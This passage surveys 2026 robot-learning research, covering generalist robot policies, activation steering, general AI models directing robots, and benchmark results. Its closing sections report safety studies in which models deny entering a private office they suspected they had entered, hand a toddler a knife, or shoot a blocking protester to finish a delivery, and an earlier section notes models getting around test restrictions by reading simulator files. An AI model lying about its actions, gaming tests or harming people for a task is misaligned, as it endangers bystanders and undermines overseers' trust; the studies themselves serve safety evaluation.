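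The model could do some short tasks from a plain instruction even though the company had collected no robot data for them. They included pressing the plunger of a coffee press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping headphones and spinning a desk fan. The model could also fold shirts on a large two-armed industrial robot, though it had no recordings of that robot handling laundry. It succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators who had never folded shirts with that robot. It gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the longer arms, instead of at the tilted angle common in the demonstrations.

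### Talking a robot through a longer task

Ai and colleagues report that simply asking π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work, because the job has many stages and can take five minutes. But a person could coach the robot through it with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". Coaching also worked for emptying the air fryer and toasting a bagel. Earlier models did very badly under coaching because they often did not follow the individual instructions.

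The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a second policy that chooses the next instruction based on the scene. This let the robot do the tasks alone about as well as it had with a coach. Nobody had to steer the arms to record new movements, but teaching a new chore still took several sessions and some further training.

Success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on new ones. Ai and colleagues are unsure how new the new tasks really were. They had not deliberately collected data for them, but the dataset is so large that it may contain related movements under other labels, and similar appliances do appear in videos of people and in recordings from other laboratories. How new the tasks were matters for predicting what the robot will manage next, but it may matter little to an owner, since a new combination of old movements can still cook the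 potato.

The model succeeded partly because its training was broad. It did much worse at the new short tasks when trained without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks than when trained without a random fifth. A detailed prompt can only get the model to make movements that its training covered in some form.

Companies that use these models still retrain them. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announces a service that lets other firms fine-tune the company's latest models. It describes a common routine of collecting demonstrations, training, testing on the robot, and using the failures to decide what to record next. The failures included inside-out clothes and an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop. One firm's robot learned to smooth the rough edges of small metal or plastic parts after four days of this routine.

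### Skills that a policy has but does not use

Even without retraining, a policy may be able to do more than its instructions bring out. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them in the Right Direction* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that reach for the wrong object although they can make the correct movement. In one simulated scene, the instruction named a pack of butter at the front, but the policy picked up something else in all 32 attempts.

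Policies like π0.5 start from random numbers and turn them into a movement over several rounds of refinement. Trying again with new random numbers is one obvious remedy, but in these scenes nearly every starting point led to the same familiar reach. Gökmen and colleagues intervene during the refinement instead. They first use existing demonstrations to find 64 small changes to the network's internal activity, each of which shifts the gripper in a consistent direction across scenes. When the robot is working, a person clicks on the right object, presses direction keys, or lets a vision-language model find it. The system then adds the mixture of changes that brings the planned movement closest to that target:

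h ← h + Σₖ αₖbₖ

Here h is the network's internal activity, bₖ is one of the 64 changes, and αₖ is its strength. The policy's weights stay the same. With this steering, the robot picked up the butter in 26 of 32 attempts.

On a physical arm, steering raised the average score from 32% to 79%, with partial successes counting as half. A rival method that adjusts the random starting numbers reached 45% with the same targets. On 62 simulated tasks that π0.5 usually failed, success rose from 5.3% to 20.6%.

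Much of the simulated gain may come from having the target, which the original policy did not receive. When the researchers moved the gripper straight towards the target and let the policy take over for the last eight centimetres, it succeeded in 16.7% of those 62 tasks. On another set of 120 tasks, this shortcut succeeded 17.9% of the time, compared with 26.4% for the policy without help and 33.1% for steering. A straight path doesn't account for obstacles or good angles of approach, which the policy has learned something about.

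Steering can also spoil movements that were already right. With steering, π0.5's success rate fell from 86.5% to 73.2% when only the objects' appearance had changed, and from 96.4% to 84.1% when only the wording had changed. A practical system would therefore have to detect when the policy needs correcting.

Steering also cannot create new movements. Gökmen and colleagues show mathematically that it only makes some of the policy's existing movements more likely. It controls where the gripper goes but not how it grips or lets go. Nearly four in five of the 62 difficult tasks still failed with steering. In those tests, the simulator supplied the target's exact position. In a kitchen, a person or another model would first have to find the right mug, and a wrong choice would send the arm to the wrong place.

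## Robots directed by general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model can often find the right mug from a camera image and an ordinary request. During 2026, many researchers let such a model direct the whole robot, as Xie and colleagues did in their trap tasks. These vision-language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, learned from huge amounts of text and images and received no further training for the robots they directed.

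The model gets an instruction, camera images and readings of the robot's position. It reasons about them in words and issues a command, which ordinary software carries out. The model then gets new images and a report of what happened. In some systems the command names a ready-made skill, such as opening a drawer, while in others it gives a position for the gripper. The model can also write a program that the robot then runs on its own. The model's weights don't change during the task, but earlier commands and results remain in its input, so it can use the record of a miss to choose a different action, which a policy without memory can't do.

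### A humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid and put the robot in a kitchen that was new to it. Astra chooses from a small library of skills: walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of one. HomeBody does not use the trained middle layer that turns images into movements in Figure's humanoids.

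The robot first explored the kitchen. Astra picked the viewpoints, and the robot recorded video, laser scans and its own joint positions. Astra used these recordings to build a three-dimensional copy of the kitchen in a simulator, so it still had a record of where things were once they were out of the camera's view.

A person then told the robot, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" and asked it to throw out a spoiled carton. The medicine was out of sight, but Astra found the right drawer from its saved images. The robot opened the drawer with its right hand, handed over the medicine and threw the carton away with its left. In another task, the robot made repeated trips across the room to gather coffee bags on the kitchen island and throw out old milk and juice.

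Every skill reports its result. To open a drawer, for example, the robot lines itself up with the handle, hooks it and walks backwards. If the hand slips off, the skill can try again using the camera. If that fails too, the skill reports the failure to Astra before Astra chooses the next step. The taught arm of 1983 received no such report, so it carried an empty gripper to the next station.

These demonstrations show that the arrangement can work, but not how often it does. The robot had also looked around the kitchen before it was given a chore, so the setting was not completely unfamiliar. Astra can only combine the skills in the library, so wiping the counter would require a new one.

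### Moving the gripper without a trained policy

A harder test gives the model no ready-made skills. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its latest Claude models still struggled to move a beach ball precisely with a robot dog. A month later, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) described giving several language models a range of robot bodies and several levels of control, down to direct motor commands. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in Anthropic's research completed between 0 and 5.5% of trials on 40 LIBERO tasks.

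Zhang, Wang and colleagues then tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks with a public ranking of 40 trained robot policies. Astra attempted each task 50 times. At every turn it received three camera views, the positions of both arms and a text record of the run so far. It replied with a target position, angle or gripper opening for one or both arms, or gave up. Software with no learned parts worked out the joint movements, rejected impossible targets and reported how far the arm ended up from the requested point. The researchers left out commands such as "pick" and "place" because these would have solved part of the task for the model.

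Astra succeeded in 22.5% of trials, more than any of the 40 policies. The same interface did little for weaker language models. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of trials and DeepSeek-Flash, in a shorter test, in 1.9%. These are the success rates by type of task:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best trained policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 5.5% |
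| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 4.6% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 6.9% |

Astra's lead comes entirely from two of the five types. It arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of trials, while no trained policy did so in more than 5%. In a tile game, it could identify the tile that matched its opponent's move but never completed the task in 50 trials, while the best trained policy did so 90% of the time. It also missed objects on a moving conveyor and knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. Broad training on text and images seems to help a model interpret an unfamiliar request but to provide little of the fine control that trained policies learn from demonstrations.

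The comparison slightly favours Astra, which received a written description of each task and its scoring stages. The trained policies ran without one.

Other tests gave similar results. On RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a success rate of 57.1% for Astra, 42.9% for the best robot model listed and 28.0% for π0.5. *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026) reports that Astra averaged 93.8% on five tasks with touch sensors. It outperformed one trained touch model, which averaged 84.6%, but not another, which averaged 96.2%.

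Astra benefits little from the demonstrations that trained policies depend on. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave it one example of each task, its overall success rate fell. In a pilot study on a two-armed robot, *VICTR* (2026) found that ten demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5. It concluded that Astra planned well but was weaker at carrying out the movements.

### When the robot has to find things out

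*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) presents ten tasks in which the robot can't see everything it needs from the start, as it can in most of these tests. The robot is an arm on a wheeled base in a simulated kitchen, and its instructions give the goal but not the missing information or how to get it. It also has to decide when it knows enough, because a run succeeds only if the robot presses a submit button when everything is in its proper place.

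Six general-purpose models attempted each task in 50 scenes, with up to 200 decisions per run. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on 5,000 demonstrations of the same ten tasks, or 366 hours of robot time, and tested it in the same scenes. The table gives success rates in percent for π0.5 and the three best general models:

| What the robot has to do | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Fine-tuned π0.5 |
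|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tokens that unlock compartments | 28 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| Search a room for a set of objects | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search in the dark with a lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn cubes to see marks on every face | 36 | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| Read labels on the underside of mugs | 34 | 38 | 16 | 0 |
| Work out how unfamiliar containers open | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Free a box held shut by a chain of bolts | 90 | 96 | 68 | 2 |
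| Reproduce a pattern with unfamiliar stamps | 2 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Level a stand with short legs | 32 | 10 | 24 | 0 |
| Find the odd parcel with a balance | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 23.8 | 23.2 | 13.8 | 0.2 |

Of the other general-purpose models, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 12.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 11.4%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 2.0%. The tests cost about $27,000 in total, or roughly $9 per attempt.

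π0.5 solved one puzzle box out of 50 and nothing else. It occasionally slid the first few bolts free but could not work through the rest of the chain. Most of its runs ended with the robot repeating the same movements or idling until time ran out. Its demonstrations were not the usual flawless ones, since they showed a robot searching, testing and sometimes failing several times before a container opened. But π0.5 keeps no record of what it has tried, and Liu and colleagues think that small errors in the unfamiliar kitchens then built up. Examples of trying something else seem to be of limited use to a policy that has no record of its last attempt.

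The general models mostly failed for another reason. When Liu and colleagues supplied the hidden information and tested single skills, Astra succeeded in 80% of trials, Opus 5.5 in 81% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 72%. All three turned a cube in every trial. They opened 30% to 60% of drawers and cabinets in these tests, but in the full tasks they opened 75% to 90% of the target compartments they tried, perhaps because by then they had adapted to the controls.

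The researchers traced each failure of these three models to the first mistake that the model did not repair:

| First unrepaired mistake | Share of failures, range over the three models |
|---|---|
| Never got the information it needed | 38–41% |
| Had the information but made a wrong decision | 25–34% |
| Chose the right action but carried it out badly | 19–23% |
| Disturbed something else in the scene | 7–13% |

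The models' cameras rarely missed a hiding place, and a drawer that the models never opened had typically appeared in their images five times or more. The models also acted too soon, for instance by boxing a parcel before any weighing could show whether it was the odd one. In the mug task, a model would tip a mug to read its label and spill the balls inside onto the floor. Each scene included an empty bowl that could have held the balls, but the models used it in only 2 to 8 of the 50 runs.

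A model may not use the record it keeps. When a cover hid how the bolts blocked one another, the robot had to find the right order by trial and error. On boxes of matching difficulty, Astra still succeeded about 96% of the time, but took 120 decisions instead of 85. Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 94% to 37%. In about half of its failed runs, it repeated its mistake as the garment-guessing agent had, pulling the same blocked bolt at least three times without changing its plan, even though its input still included every earlier attempt.

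The models also gave up in different ways. Opus 5.5 often ended the run itself before using all the decisions it was allowed. Astra nearly always pressed the submit button, but only 27% of its submissions were correct.

### Programs that the model writes

Asking a large model for every movement is slow, but a robot can avoid the wait if the model writes a control program beforehand. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a pair of physical robot arms, using five tasks that included putting a banana in a bowl, standing a cup upright and stacking blocks.

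For each task, the model wrote a program, ran it, looked at what had gone wrong and revised it. It also had to learn the reverse task, such as taking the banana out again, so it could practise without a person resetting the scene. Practice stopped after ten successes in a row or after 12 hours. The researchers then froze the program and ran it in ten scenes that an operator had arranged.

Astra's frozen programs scored 41%. When Astra stayed in control and chose each command from the live images, it scored 88%, although this test used only five scenes per task. Runs also took longer, with a median of 12.8 minutes instead of 3.8. Fable 5.1 gained almost nothing from staying in control. Even then, it wrote and ran a script for nearly every command.

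The models' success during practice was also a poor predictor of their success in the operator's scenes, because they had practised on arrangements they had set up themselves.

A program could fail in a new scene because of a rule the model wrote for an old one. Suppose that during practice a model detects occasional errors in the camera's measurements of a cup's height, so it adds a line that cancels the grasp whenever the measured height is more than two centimetres from the usual one. This prevents several bad grasps. But when the operator puts out a taller cup, the same line cancels the grasp, even though the robot could easily have held the cup. The pump-assembly program of 1983 contained similar checks. An AI model can write and revise these checks much faster than an engineer, but once the program is frozen it can still react only in ways its author anticipated.

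Programs and trained policies have different weaknesses, however. In simulation, Wang and colleagues introduced hidden faults such as worn gripper pads or a badly calibrated arm. Programs kept working under faults that did not move the camera, while a trained vision-language-action model kept working when the camera moved, even though many such models did badly in the earlier camera tests.

Revision takes time to work. With the hidden faults, Claude Opus 5 needed a median of 28 minutes to reach its first success, so 20-minute sessions ended too early. One hour-long session beat the best of three 20-minute sessions by 66 percentage points.

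Models can also save routines and notes for later tasks. In one simulated task, the model Kimi-k3 had to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Without a saved routine, its program lowered the fingers onto the banana and failed in all ten test scenes. With a routine saved from an earlier banana task, which located the banana's long axis and pinched across it, the program succeeded in all ten. But mistakes in saved routines and notes carry over just as easily. Some models also got around the test's restrictions, for example by reading object shapes from the simulator's files, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

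### Good answers in text, bad conduct in a robot

A general-purpose model has also been trained in how to treat people, unlike an arm trained to shelve mugs. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested whether that training still works when the model controls a robot. They put five Claude models through six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot.

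The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but when directing the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

The researchers built these tests to provoke failures, so 30 in 100 is not the rate to expect in a home. The difference between the text and robot results is more informative, because both sets of tests used the same situations.

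Misperception could explain the knife case. A model with good aims may still do something dangerous if it mistakes the knife for a spoon or doesn't recognize that the person asking is a toddler. Misperception is less able to explain the office case. Poor vision might have led the robot through the wrong door, but Fable 5.1 at least suspected where it had been when it answered. An honest reply would have admitted the doubt, and a better camera would not have made the reply honest.

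*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) helps separate the two explanations because it varies how visible the danger is. In its 91 hazardous simulated scenes, following a harmless-sounding instruction can hurt someone, for example when the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat sits in the way of the door. Some instructions mention the danger, while others leave it to the image. Models did the most harm when only the image showed the danger, which suggests that perception matters a good deal. In about half of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the hazard or the victim.

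In the other half it did mention one of them, and the harm still happened. When the researchers asked whether the instructions were risky, ten of the twelve general models said yes to more than 87% of the dangerous ones. When the same models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of runs. Some of these models could evidently recognise a danger when asked about it, yet they acted as though it were not there. Misperception alone does not explain this, and it is unclear whether the models had the wrong aim. While working to finish a task, they may not consider whether it is dangerous unless someone asks.

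In a more extreme test, *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models to deliver a package with a simulated robot that had a gun. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance, then continued the delivery. Bad eyesight would not easily explain this, so wrong priorities seem more likely, at least for some models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone, so controlling a robot does not by itself cause this behaviour.

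Policies trained only for robots are not a safe alternative. The eight vision-language-action models in *Look Before You Jump In* almost never refused a dangerous instruction. They caused little harm only because they could rarely carry out instructions, and fine-tuning them on the tasks made them more harmful.
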